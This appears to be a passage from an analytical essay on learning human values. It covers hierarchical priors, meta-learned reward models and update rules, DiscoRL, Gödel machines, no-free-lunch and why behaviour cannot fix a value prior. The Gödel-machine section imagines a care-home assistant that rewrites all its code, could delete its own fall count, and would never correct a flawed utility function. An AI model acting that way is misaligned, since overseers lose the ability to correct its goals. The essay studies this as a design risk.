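B = √{ [D(H‖H₀) + ln(2n/δ)] / [2(n − 1)] }

H₀ is the hyperprior, and H is the distribution over priors after training. P is a prior drawn from H, Qᵢ is the distribution over hypotheses that the learner reaches from P after mᵢ examples of task i, and E averages over draws of P. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another.

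Term A shrinks as each task supplies more data, but term B shrinks only as the number of tasks grows, so spending a thousand hours with each of five residents does not reduce B. If D(H‖H₀) is 5 and δ is 0.05, B is 0.78 for ten tasks, 0.26 for a hundred and 0.09 for a thousand. With fewer than seven tasks, B is above 1 and the bound guarantees nothing, because no error can exceed 1. If the average of D(Qᵢ‖P) is also 5 and there are a hundred tasks, A falls from 0.48 with fifty examples per task to 0.16 with five hundred. Bounds like this are usually loose, and real learners often do much better, but the difference in how the two terms shrink is still informative.

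D(H‖H₀) penalises moving away from the hyperprior. If the hyperprior gave zero probability to the priors that the evidence favours, the penalty for moving to them would be infinite. So the guarantee doesn't help the resident whose main concern is to avoid being a burden, unless at least one candidate prior includes that possibility.

Baxter assumes that all tasks, including future ones, come independently from a single distribution, and so do Amit and Meir.

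### Learning moral priorities from a community

People seem to do something like this when they learn morality. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) proposes a hierarchical model of how a child who sees a few people make a few decisions comes to judge cases involving strangers. In the model, each person gives some weight to six principles: concern for oneself, for kin, for one's own group, for everybody, for people with whom one trades favours, and for members of a wider cooperative community. Individuals' weights vary around their group's norm, and the learner infers both together.

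They tested the model in a simulated society of twenty agents in two groups. The learner watched agents make choices, such as whether to give up some welfare so that somebody else could gain more. No two decisions were alike, and most were made by the learner's own relatives and group. Its estimates became steadily more accurate from 500 to 1,000 to 2,000 observations. It quickly learned the priorities of its relatives and its own group, but its estimates for the other group remained quite uncertain.

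The learner pools information in two ways. Once it knows that someone cares a great deal about kin, it can predict how that person will treat a cousin it has never encountered. Once it knows the group's norm, it has a reasonable starting point for a member it has hardly seen. The results come from simulations and don't show that children learn this way. The researchers also supplied the six principles, told the learner who belonged to which group, and fixed in advance how much people vary around the norm. They list several things the principles leave out, including rules that forbid an act regardless of its consequences.

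Giving the learner a single norm for everyone would instead mean assuming that moral priorities don't vary systematically between groups. An AI assistant built this way would apply what it learned about its own community directly to another, and would be much more confident about people it had barely observed.

### Reward models for individual people

Researchers in machine learning arrived at similar methods because people rarely supply enough examples of what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations of behaviour, but many reward functions fit when there are only a few demonstrations. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2018) uses demonstrations of other tasks to narrow the possibilities. For instance, a household robot should avoid obstacles and keep a reasonable distance from people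 whatever its errand.

Xu and colleagues' method learns a starting reward function that a few small adjustments can fit to a new task. During training, it adjusts the starting point to some demonstrations of a task and checks the result against other demonstrations of the same task. The starting point then serves as a learned prior. They reported that the method learned rewards from images with substantially less data than earlier methods, under the standard assumption that a new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks.

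Recent work treats each user of a chatbot as a task. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers by how much people would like them, and developers commonly train one model on everybody's ratings, which averages away disagreements. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, instead trained a language model to predict a user's next choice from a handful of that user's earlier choices. They had other language models invent the training users, including 1,500 personas for general questions, and generated more than a million preferences. They then tested the model on 50 real people with 11 questions each. Answers tailored to a person's earlier choices won 68% of comparisons with the original model's answers and 72% with those of a model trained on the same kind of data without personalisation.

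Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, used real ratings from the start. They built each person's reward model as a weighted mix of two shared scoring functions, and trained the starting weights so that a single adjustment to a new person's few ratings would work well. They tested the method on PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, using 1,287 people with about six conversations each. It correctly predicted which answer a person would prefer 64.9% or 65.3% of the time, depending on the pretrained model underneath. Using one reward model for everybody gave 64.4%, and learning each person's weights without the shared starting point gave 63.1%. With so few ratings per person, learning separate weights was worse than ignoring individual differences, and adapting from a shared starting point was slightly better than either.

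Other designs keep more of the Bayesian method. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) learns from earlier users which preferences tend to go together, then applies Bayes' rule to a new user's answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) infers a probability distribution over a new user's weights, whereas Cai and colleagues choose a single set of weights. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) carries a person's preferences over to new subjects. Its win rate rose from 59.5% with no examples from the new subject to 73.2% with five.

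The clearest measure of how much other people's data help comes from consumer choices. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) compared an uninformed prior with a hierarchical prior fitted to other people in the same survey, on 100 test people from each of seven datasets. It scored the predictions for each person before the learner had seen any of that person's choices.

| Choice | Uninformed prior | Prior learned from other people |
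|---|---|---|
| US car buyers, three vehicles | 33.6% | 64.0% |
| Chinese car buyers, three vehicles | 36.3% | 50.5% |
| Bank customers, two credit-card offers | 51.0% | 74.1% |

These gains are large when the learner has no data on a person, and they shrink as it observes that person's own choices. The two groups of car buyers answered the same questionnaire, but the gain from pooling was 30 points in one country and 14 in the other, perhaps because the Chinese buyers agreed less with one another.

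That paper's main aim was to get a prior when there are no earlier customers to learn from. The researchers gave a language model a few facts about each new person, such as age and income, and asked how much that person would value each feature. This beat the uninformed prior by 5 to 40 points. But the model's stated ranges were far too narrow. On their development dataset, the researchers had to widen them about sixteenfold before the resulting prior learned from new choices as fast as a simple broad one. A language model may therefore estimate a population's average fairly well but its spread poorly.

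### Whether the people form one population

All of this depends on the new person resembling the earlier ones. Arcanjo and colleagues say that the earlier users' preferences must come from the same population as the new user's, and that the earlier users must have done a comparable task.

Singh and colleagues designed their training data to meet a condition of this kind. They checked how often the simulated users disagreed and generated new data where disagreement was too high, because a meta-learner can transfer knowledge between users only if their preferences overlap. They also rewrote vague personas until each one chose consistently. In most of the work they left out preferences that depend on moral or political values and kept to topics like travel, where amplifying someone's bias would do little harm. That was a sensible precaution, but it makes the success with 50 real people weak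 evidence about value learning, since people's values may overlap less than their travel preferences.

Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) tested the assumption in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*. A language model played students who each asked a tutor 24 questions. For every question, the system showed answers in two of six teaching styles, and the student picked one. The system learned a prior from finished sessions and used it for the next student. The researchers measured how far the answers shown fell short of the best available pair. Over three runs of 350 sessions, using the learned prior reduced this shortfall by 23% to 26% compared with learning each student's preferences from scratch. The reduction grew from 14–16% in the first quarter of the sessions to 27–31% in the last.

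They then created a population with no shared structure, where using the learned prior made the shortfall 13% larger than learning about each user separately. In a second control, they shuffled the teaching-style labels separately for each student, and pooling did no measurable harm.

To prevent the harm, Puech and colleagues added a gate that compares how well the learned prior predicted past users' choices with how well the system would have predicted them by learning each user separately. The system uses the learned prior only while it predicts better. With the gate, the loss in the unstructured population disappeared. This improves on assuming that all users belong together, because the system can now drop that assumption when the evidence is against it.

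The gate opens or closes for all users at once, though, so it protects them only when pooling fails on average across the population. An unusual student in an otherwise uniform class still gets the class's prior. The system partly allows for this by always reserving a share of its prior for students unlike any it has met, but that share can fall to about 5% after 350 students.

The prior also has to include how much people differ, or it pulls the system's estimates towards an average that suits few of them. On a set of sessions built from just eight student profiles, two older methods that learn only the average preference did worse than learning each student's preferences separately. Assuming that everyone is close to a single type increased the new system's shortfall by 9% to 30%.

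*Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026) reports a case where meta-learning failed to transfer. Each user was a task, and training adjusted the prompts but not the language model. The paper connects this failure to the known risk that a meta-learner can score well by exploiting shortcuts in its training tasks without learning to adapt to new ones.

Pooling can fail for some people even when average accuracy is good. In the results of Cai and colleagues, accuracy for the worst-served tenth of new users was about 38%, below the 50% expected from a coin toss. Part of that must be bad luck, because each person had only about three conversations in the test, so some would score low by chance. The researchers also gave extra weight in training to the people for whom the model did worst, but this raised the figure by less than one percentage point. Baxter points out that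 a low average error doesn't rule out terrible results on some tasks, and shows that the share of such tasks is at most the average error divided by the error level one wants to avoid. With an average error of 35%, up to 70% of people could therefore get predictions no better than a coin toss.

The assistant in the care home could also learn whether to pool the residents. Suppose it gives a 50% probability to the pooled prior and 50% to a prior under which each resident independently has a 0.55 chance of putting safety first. The first resident's priority leaves these probabilities unchanged, whatever it is, because both priors gave her the same 0.55 chance of putting safety first. After the second resident, the probability of the pooled prior rises to 60% if the two have the same priority and falls to 34% if they differ. The assistant will need to observe a fair number of residents to tell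 which prior is right.

### When there is only one case

The most ambitious value learner would learn what humanity as a whole values and act for everyone. Because there is only one humanity, this learner would permanently have the problem that the assistant has with its first resident. Evidence about a single case cannot distinguish two hierarchies that give that case the same marginal prior.

The theorems lead to the same conclusion. With one task, the bracket in Baxter's formula is a + b, so the learner bears the full penalty for not knowing the prior. Term B in Amit and Meir's bound has n − 1 in its denominator, so with one task it divides by zero and the bound guarantees nothing. Baxter remarks that learning the right bias makes little sense with only one task, because the ideal bias would be one that already solves it. A hyperprior then has only the benefit described in the previous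 section, which is that it lets designers combine their guesses into a prior that leaves less out.

An obvious reply is that humanity isn't really one case. Its billions of people, many cultures and long history could each supply the many cases that a hierarchical learner needs.

People are the most plentiful cases from which to learn a prior. They are also the right cases for an assistant that serves individuals, because its next task is another person. A prior learned from a billion people describes what the next person is likely to want, but an AI acting for everybody must decide how to weigh people against each other when they disagree. That question is about all of them together, so it comes up once rather than once per person.

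People who live at the same time also share influences, so their views are less independent than their number suggests. Suppose that the variance in people's views across history is 1, with 0.1 coming from the period they live in and 0.9 from individual differences. The average view of n people from a single period then has a variance of 0.1 + 0.9/n. For a million people, that is barely above 0.1, about the same as for ten people picked independently from all of history, and asking a second million would hardly reduce it. If nearly everyone in a period is wrong about who deserves moral concern, a learner that pools their opinions will become very sure of the mistake.

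Including people from different cultures would add some of the missing variation. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues note that some societies regard favouring relatives as corruption, while others regard it as a duty. But term B would then depend on the number of cultures. With the same figures as before, a hundred independent cultures would leave term B at 0.26, and cultures that have traded with, conquered and converted one another for centuries are hardly independent. Someone must also decide where one culture ends and the next begins. The simulated learner was told which two groups there were, and from only two it could have learned very little about how much groups vary in general.

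A prior learned from too few cases can predict worse than an uninformed one. Arcanjo and colleagues found that, among the Chinese car buyers, hierarchical priors fitted to fewer than about six people were badly overconfident and had worse log loss than the uninformed prior. An AI that inferred the range of possible human values from five or six civilisations could make the same mistake, with far more serious consequences.

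Historical periods are harder still to treat as interchangeable cases, because each grows out of the one before. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also simulated how values change from one generation to the next. Their agents began by caring mostly about kin and their own group. Each generation watched the last and moved its values towards those of the people it cared about. Copying only blends values that already exist, so the agents also adjusted their principles to fit their feelings about particular individuals, as a man prejudiced against gay people might after learning that his son is gay.

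Impartial principles dominated after three generations when a quarter of each generation became attached to somebody chosen at random, and after about ten when attachments depended on who normally met whom. Without the adjustment to personal feelings, values barely changed. A learner that treated the first nine generations of the slower society as interchangeable cases would have predicted that the next few would also favour their own kind, when in fact impartial values were taking over.

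An AI could instead try to learn how values change. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues can rerun their simulated society many times to see how the pattern of change varies, but an AI would have only one human history to learn it from.

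## Learned update rules and the assumptions they inherit

An AI that learned about values from a single human history would still need a rule for drawing conclusions from it. In most of the examples so far, a designer supplied that rule, usually Bayes' rule. Meta-learning can replace the designer's rule with one learned in training.

Meta-learning uses two loops. In the inner loop, the system learns about one task, such as one resident. In the outer loop, a training procedure checks how well the inner loop did on many tasks and adjusts it to do better on later ones. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) gives the standard definition of inductive bias, which is anything other than the data that influences a learner's conclusion. Starting beliefs and update rules are both inductive biases, and meta-learning tries to learn them from experience.

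### Learning where to start

Model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, which Chelsea Finn and colleagues published in 2017, learns only a starting point. Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, set out how it works. A model begins every task with the same weights θ, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. The procedure divides the examples from each training task into two groups. It uses the first group to adjust the weights by one or a few steps of gradient descent, which moves them in the direction that reduces the model's error fastest. It then tests the adjusted weights on the second group. With a single step, the quantity to minimise is

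L(θ) = (1/J) Σⱼ Tⱼ(φⱼ), where φⱼ = θ − α∇Sⱼ(θ)

J is the number of tasks and α is the step size. Sⱼ and Tⱼ are the average log losses on the first and second groups of examples from task j, and φⱼ is the weights after the inner loop has adjusted them to that task. The outer loop moves θ a little in a direction that reduces L(θ), and the cycle repeats with more tasks. The starting weights may predict badly before the adjustment, because the outer loop scores them only afterward. The method that Xu and colleagues used to learn reward functions from a few demonstrations has the same structure.

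Grant and colleagues showed that MAML amounts to estimating a prior. The correspondence is exact in linear regression, where a few gradient steps from θ give the answer that a Bayesian learner with a Gaussian prior centred on θ would find most probable.

For example, suppose the assistant has to predict how long each resident likes to walk, and the outer loop has set the starting estimate at 20 minutes. A new resident's first two walks average 40 minutes, and each gradient step closes a fifth of the gap between the estimate and that average. The estimate is 24 minutes after one step, 27.2 after two and about 38 after ten. A Bayesian learner would also estimate 24 minutes if its prior were centred on 20 minutes and had the weight of eight observed walks. The matching prior has the weight of about three and a half walks for two steps and about a quarter of a walk for ten.

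The outer loop set the centre of the prior, but whoever chose the size and number of the steps determined how hard the prior is to move. Unlike an ordinary prior, this one doesn't lose influence as data accumulates. If the resident takes five walks that average 40 minutes, one step still gives an estimate of 24 minutes, which now matches a prior worth twenty walks. Grant and colleagues point out that the outer loop could also learn how to scale and combine the steps, and so learn the prior's spread as well as its centre.

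The correspondence is looser for neural networks. Taking only a few gradient steps still acts as an implicit prior that keeps the weights near θ, but the resulting weights may not be the ones a Bayesian learner would find most probable.

MAML learns the single prior that best explains the training tasks. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes. It doesn't average over a hyperprior, so it ignores uncertainty about the prior itself. If the first three residents all put independence first, the best-fitting share of residents who do so is 100%, which gives "safety first" zero probability for the fourth. A hyperprior spread evenly over all possible shares would give "safety first" 20%. A Gaussian prior never reaches zero, so the mistake would be milder in the walking example. The mistake also shrinks as the number of training tasks grows.

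### Learning the whole procedure

MAML's inner loop uses gradient descent, an update rule that people wrote. A neural network with a memory can instead learn the entire rule. For example, a network can be trained to predict coin tosses. After each toss, it updates its memory, which is a set of internal numbers, and outputs a probability that the next toss will be heads. During training, a program picks a coin, tosses it twenty times, scores each prediction by log loss and adjusts the network's weights, then repeats the process with another coin. After training, the weights are fixed, and the network learns about each new coin only by updating its memory. The weights determine how each toss changes the memory, so they serve as the update rule.

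Nobody programs Bayes' rule into this network, yet training pushes it towards Bayes' rule anyway. Take all the training sequences that begin with three heads. The network has received the same input in each of them, so it has to make the same prediction. The prediction with the lowest average log loss is the fraction of those sequences in which the fourth toss is also heads. Coins biased towards heads produce more of these sequences and therefore count for more in the fraction, in exactly the proportion that Bayes' rule prescribes:

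P(next toss | tosses so far) = Σ P(next toss | coin) × P(coin | tosses so far)

The sum runs over the coins. The prior used in computing the last term is the task distribution, the population of tasks that training samples from. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) makes this argument in general form and concludes that a slow learning system can learn "an entire reasoning procedure".

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on fourteen small tasks whose best possible strategy they could calculate. A network predicted the next observation in ten of the tasks and chose between two levers with unknown payoffs in the other four. After training, the networks behaved almost identically to an ideal Bayesian learner.

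Mikulik and colleagues also compared the networks' internal workings with the ideal learner's. For coins, the ideal learner only needs to count heads and tails. The researchers could translate a network's memory into the ideal learner's record and recover the right outputs. Translating in the other direction sometimes failed, probably because the networks stored details that make no difference, such as whether the tail came first or second in three tosses.

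These tasks were simple enough to solve exactly. Mikulik and colleagues add that the result requires both a network that can represent the best strategy and training that reaches it. When they replaced the network's memory with a short window of recent observations, performance fell sharply.

### Ten heads in a row

The ideal learner for coins starts with α imaginary heads and β imaginary tails, adds each real toss to the matching count, and predicts heads with probability equal to the heads count divided by the total. The starting counts describe the population of coins by specifying a Beta(α, β) distribution over their probabilities of heads.

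Suppose two networks have learned this rule perfectly, but from different coins. One trained on coins with biases drawn from Beta(10, 10), so about 95% of them had a chance of heads between 0.29 and 0.71. The other trained on coins with biases spread evenly from 0 to 1, which is Beta(1, 1). Both networks then see a new coin land heads on all ten of its flips.

- The first network predicts heads with probability (10 + 10)/(20 + 10) = 20/30, or 0.67.
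- The second predicts heads with probability (1 + 10)/(2 + 10) = 11/12, or 0.92.

Both networks have updated correctly on the same evidence. The estimate of 0.67 is probably closer for a coin from somebody's pocket, and 0.92 for one from a magician's box. But neither network can use the ten heads to infer which population the coin came from, because each was trained on only one.

The first network would need a hundred heads in a row to reach 0.92, and even that figure describes an ideal learner more than a real one. Coins from Beta(10, 10) produce such a run about once in a billion attempts, and the training sequences were only twenty tosses long. A real network's training would include nothing like it, and so would not determine how the network responded. Mikulik and colleagues found that networks trained on twenty steps still did well at thirty, which is reassuring about small departures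 from training but is little evidence about large ones.

An assistant trained on the records of residents who were mostly afraid of falling would be like the first network. After ten refusals in a row, it might be only two-thirds sure of something that an assistant with different training would consider nearly settled.

### Which prior a trained model acts on

"The task distribution" can mean either the tasks used in training or the population they came from. Suppose training uses just three coins, with biases of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, drawn from the Beta(10, 10) population. A network could treat those three as the only possible coins. After ten heads, it would then predict a 0.58 chance of another, and its prediction would never exceed 0.6 however many heads it saw. If it instead treated the coins as a sample from the population, it would predict 0.67 after the same ten heads.

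Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, call these the memorizing predictor and the generalizing predictor. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots, on three kinds of problem, including estimating the mix of coloured balls in an urn. They varied the number of distinct tasks and the length of training, and found that the models nearly always behaved like one predictor or the other. The models memorised when there were few tasks and generalised when there were many. With an intermediate number, they often generalised at first and switched to memorising as training went on.

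Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a competition between fit and simplicity:

log odds of memorising = γN^(1−a) × ΔL − ΔK

N is the length of training, and ΔL is how much better the memorising predictor fits the training data. ΔK is how much more complex that predictor is, and it increases with the number of tasks the predictor has to store. γ and a are constants, and a third constant adjusts the complexity term. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favours the simpler, generalising predictor. The memorising predictor's advantage in fit then accumulates until it outweighs the complexity term. This takes disproportionately longer when there are more tasks. The researchers fitted only those three constants and could predict the models' outputs closely, with a rank correlation of 0.97 on the urn problem. They also found that larger networks memorised more.

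The researchers chose settings where two predictors account for almost all of a model's behaviour, and a model that learns about people could have many more strategies available. The result still complicates the idea that designers choose the prior by choosing the training tasks, because the prior also depends on how long they train and how big the network is. They may not notice which prior they got. An assistant that trains for too long on the records of forty residents might treat every newcomer as one of those forty. A woman unlike any of them would then fall outside the support of its prior, even though the designers meant the forty as a sample. They could discover this only by testing the assistant on residents whose records they had kept out of training.

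### Learning rules that machines discovered

Researchers already knew the best strategy for coins. A harder test is whether training can find a good rule when nobody knows the best one. Most work on this question concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) examined whether a machine could find alternatives to concepts that researchers had developed over years, such as the value function, which estimates future reward. The system learned a rule from simple tasks such as grid worlds, and the rule transferred to Atari video games.

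Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, the web page for their paper in *Nature*, describe a much larger effort. Each agent plays its own game and outputs probabilities for its next action and a set of predictions, some of which have no assigned meaning. A second neural network, the meta-network, defines how the agent should change both outputs based on its rewards. The meta-network starts random, so at first the agents learn nothing useful. The outer loop measures how well the agents play after their updates, calculates which small change to the meta-network would have improved that result, and makes the change. The researchers then freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

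They called the result DiscoRL. Disco57, a version learned from 57 Atari games, also successfully trained agents on two collections of games that were new to it and had quite different screens and available actions. A second version, Disco103, was learned from 103 games. DiscoRL matched or beat the best human-designed rules on the benchmarks the team tried, and it improved as the team added more games and more variety. Some of the predictions with no assigned meaning came to track upcoming large rewards or how undecided the agent would be in later choices.

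This is good evidence for the optimist's view from the first section. The team did not know what the rule would be, and the rule relies on quantities that nobody programmed it to compute. But people chose the games, the form of the meta-network and the method for adjusting it, and the makers of each game had already decided what earns points.

*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) tested whether the training games could be random instead, by applying DiscoRL's procedure to games that consist of randomly generated neural networks. The resulting rule beat an untrained one on all 26 test games, six of which people had designed. On those six, however, it always did worse than DQN, a standard hand-designed algorithm, and it beat Disco103 on only one.

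The random games reflected many design choices. Every game had four actions and lasted exactly 128 steps. Half of the reward depended on matching a randomly generated strategy, so the agent got feedback at each step. Gaspard also kept only games on which a close relative of DQN could outperform simple repeated actions. The learned rule struggled with Acrobot, where an agent must build up momentum to reach its goal. It took far longer than DQN to make progress and ended with an average score of −227, compared with DQN's −82. Gaspard suggests that short games with constant feedback may provide little training in planning ahead. The rule may also have had too little training overall, because the experiment used under 1% of the experience used for Disco57.

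Disco103 also reflects its training, as Luo and Li (2026) found in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* when they used it to train agents alongside partners that were learning too. None of the games it was originally trained on had such partners. In a short navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.07. But when Luo and Li paired the trained agent with the partner as it had been at the start, the score was 0.12 lower than before training, so the partner's adaptation had hidden the agent's decline.

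Disco103 did better in other tests. In a simulated kitchen, agents trained with it scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 2.99 for agents trained with a standard method for teams. Luo and Li attribute some of the rule's weaknesses to the fact that it doesn't account for how an agent's updates change what its partner learns. A value learner would need to account for this, because a resident who finds that the assistant ignores polite requests will start asking in other ways.

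A successor, *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, October 2026), searches through program code. It begins with a working reinforcement-learning algorithm and has a language model propose changes to five of the algorithm's components, such as how it estimates value and how it explores. The system trains agents with each version and keeps the versions that earn the most reward. It improved on the starting algorithm in all 26 combinations of algorithm and task, with median gains of 40%, 84% and 32% for the three algorithms. When the researchers started from stronger open-source versions of one algorithm, performance still improved on all nine tasks, but the median gain was only 2.6%, so part of the larger gains must have come from weak starting points.

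People can read the rules that this method finds, which makes bad assumptions easier to catch than in a neural network. Li and colleagues could see, for instance, that 16 of the 17 best programs for one algorithm had independently adopted an error measure that gives less weight to extreme errors. They also tested four of the programs on eight tasks not used to find them. Three beat the baseline on six or seven of the eight. The fourth did so on only two, probably because it relied on fixed step counts, visible in its code, that suited its original task.

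The way the outer loop scores candidates also shapes the update rule it selects. To save computing time, Li and colleagues first train each candidate for only 50,000 steps, and they acknowledge that this discards algorithms that start slowly and finish well. An outer loop that scored care home assistants on their first week with a resident would probably favour those that reach conclusions quickly.

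### A program that can rewrite all of itself

In all these methods, the inner loop cannot change the outer loop. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes a design without that division. A Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving method and a proof searcher, which looks for a proof that making a particular change now would lead to higher utility than leaving the code alone. When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine makes the change. Because the machine could find a better change later if it left the code alone, the proof must also show that changing now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that each change is the best one available, given what the machine can prove.

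What it can prove depends on its starting axioms. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) lists six kinds, which cover the hardware, rewards and costs, the environment, uncertainty and the handling of symbols, the machine's initial state, and utility. The environment axioms restrict the world to a set of possible probability distributions, much as the support of a prior does. Schmidhuber's typical utility function is the expected sum of future rewards:

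u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the machine's state, Env is its environment's state, r is the reward at each moment, and T is the end of the machine's life. Axioms specify which inputs count as reward. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a certain two-digit input adds 3 to the total. *2006* (2007), a shorter account of the design, describes the goal as an "arbitrary user-defined utility function".

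If the care home assistant were a Gödel machine with an axiom that added 3 to its total utility for each day without a fall, it could replace its planner, its method of reading residents and eventually its proof searcher. It could even delete the fall count and reward itself for garden walks, but only after proving that this would lead to more days without a fall. Evidence that residents hate the locked door would matter only if it was relevant to falls. The machine could rewrite everything, but it would have no reason to correct a mistake in its utility function, because it would judge every correction by that function.

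The designers could instead define utility as giving each resident what she values, and add axioms about how behaviour reflects values. The machine would then learn about values, and the axioms would contain its value prior and its model of humans. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* adapts the Gödel machine and makes its dependence on the axioms and utility function explicit by supplying both from outside, as data that the program can read but not alter.

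A Gödel machine must also ignore any improvement it can't prove is an improvement. Schmidhuber answers that where no proof exists, humans can't do much either. That answer seems inadequate, since every other method in this section adopts changes because they did well in trials, without proof.

### What stays fixed

| Method | What it can change | What people still choose |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | The starting weights | Gradient descent within each task, the size and number of steps, the network, the training tasks, the loss |
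| Network with memory | The whole procedure for learning within a task | The type and size of network, the training tasks and their length, the loss, the outer optimiser |
| DiscoRL | How an agent learns from reward, and what some of its predictions mean | The games and their scoring, the form of the meta-network, the outer optimiser |
| RLDiscover | The code of five components | The original algorithm, the five components, the tasks, the measure of reward, the screening |
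| Gödel machine | In principle, all of its code | The starting program, the axioms, the utility function |

The outer optimiser is the procedure that makes the outer loop's changes. The first three methods use some form of gradient descent, while RLDiscover uses a search in which a language model suggests the changes and a program tests them.

The right-hand column doesn't get much shorter as the middle one grows, but different choices come to matter most. In the walking example, someone who doubted the starting estimate of 20 minutes could allow more gradient steps, and the answer would approach the resident's own average wherever it began. A network with memory doesn't offer that option, because its entire way of learning came from the training tasks. The choice of tasks therefore matters more when the update rule is learned instead of written by hand.

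This can still be worthwhile, because designers who could never write down a formula for how people differ may be able to collect examples of people instead. They can then make that sample larger and more varied without understanding everything in it. Mikulik and colleagues similarly suggest that meta-learning could approximate ideal Bayesian learning for populations that nobody knows how to model.

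Once training stops, though, the network's weights fix what it will conclude from any possible sequence of observations. Training changed this mapping from evidence to values, but the finished assistant cannot change it. Designers could keep the outer loop running after deployment, so that each new resident altered the weights. The mapping would then keep changing, but always in the direction that the same outer objective rewards.

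### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning seems to show that some choice of this kind is unavoidable. In the theorem, a target is any function that assigns one of k possible answers to each input in a finite set. A learning algorithm receives the correct answers for some of the inputs, and its error is the share of the remaining inputs that it gets wrong. The average of this error, taken uniformly over all possible targets, is 1 − 1/k for every algorithm, which is what guessing at random would achieve.

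The proof is a counting argument. Suppose there are ten situations in which a resident either accepts help or refuses it, and the assistant has seen six of them. There are sixteen ways to fill in the other four, and all sixteen fit the evidence. Whatever the assistant predicts, it makes no mistakes in one of the sixteen cases, one mistake in four, two in six, three in four, and four in one. The average is two mistakes out of four predictions, so a sophisticated algorithm does no better on average than one that always predicts "refuse".

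The No Free Lunch theorem also applies to meta-learning. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) points out that a scientist with a fixed way of choosing among learning algorithms is also a learning algorithm, so the theorem covers the scientist's choices. It covers a meta-learner's outer loop for the same reason. If we give equal weight to every possible combination of residents' answers, the records of forty residents contain no information about the forty-first.

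The usual reply is that real-world problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible problems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) argues that nothing justifies the uniform distribution, and that adopting it amounts to assuming from the start that learning is impossible. For example, giving equal probability to every possible sequence of coin tosses means being certain that the coin is fair and the tosses are independent, so after ten heads the next toss still has a 0.5 chance of heads. Giving equal probability to every possible bias of the coin can seem just as neutral, but it allows learning, so after the same ten heads the chance rises to 0.92.

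Under other distributions, some algorithms are better than others. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows this for a prior that favours targets with short descriptions, but, as with Solomonoff's prior, somebody has to choose the description language.

The reply refutes the claim that all learning algorithms are equally good, but it doesn't remove the need for assumptions, and its defenders don't say that it does. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* describes many standard algorithms as taking two inputs, the data and a model that expresses a bias, and holds that we can reasonably ask them only to do as well as possible relative to that model. Jose and Simeone (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning and Applications*, likewise take the theorem to mean that effective learning needs prior assumptions. Meta-learning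 infers some of these assumptions from earlier tasks, but it also assumes that new tasks come from the same source.

For coins and games, people can check that further assumption by trying the learned rule on a new coin or game and looking at the score, as Gaspard did with Acrobot. A meta-learned value learner needs a similar check, but people can use past residents' records only to test its predictions of what those residents did and said, not its conclusions about what they valued.

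## Why observed behaviour cannot correct a value prior by itself

Records of past residents' behaviour can't test the assistant's conclusions about values, because those conclusions also depend on its model of how people's values affect their behaviour. If that model is uncertain too, the same behaviour can support quite different conclusions about what the residents valued.

### Two readings of the same refusals

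A resident often refuses the assistant's arm on the stairs. She may put independence first and want to walk alone (the proud reading), or she may put safety first and not trust a machine beside her (the frightened reading). Each reading pairs a set of values with a human model.

Suppose both readings give a 60% chance that she refuses on any occasion, and the designers start with odds of 3:1 in favour of the proud reading. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.6 when she refuses and by 0.4/0.4 when she accepts. Both ratios equal one, so after a thousand observations the odds are still 3:1.

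How the assistant treats her depends on these odds. With the payoffs used earlier, a solitary walk scores +5.5 at 3:1 in favour of the proud reading and −3.5 at 3:1 in favour of the frightened one. Two assistants that started with opposite odds could watch her for years and agree on every prediction, yet still disagree about the garden door.

A hyperprior doesn't help. Suppose one designer gives the proud reading 90%, another gives it 60%, and the hyperprior puts half its weight on each. The marginal prior is 75%, which is 3:1 again. Both candidate priors predict a refusal with probability 0.6, so no observation changes their weights. The designers could add another level to learn the weights, but the evidence wouldn't change that level either, so the 3:1 would still come from somebody's choice.

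Observing more residents doesn't help if both readings fit all of them. Meta-learning doesn't help either, because the outer loop scores predictions and the two readings make the same ones. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a more general result. Suppose two possible worlds produce the same records with the same probabilities but require different actions. A procedure that uses only the records will have the same probability of choosing any given action in both worlds. Its chances of being right in the two worlds therefore add up to at most one, so in at least one world it is right no more than half the time. This remains true however many records of the same kind are added.

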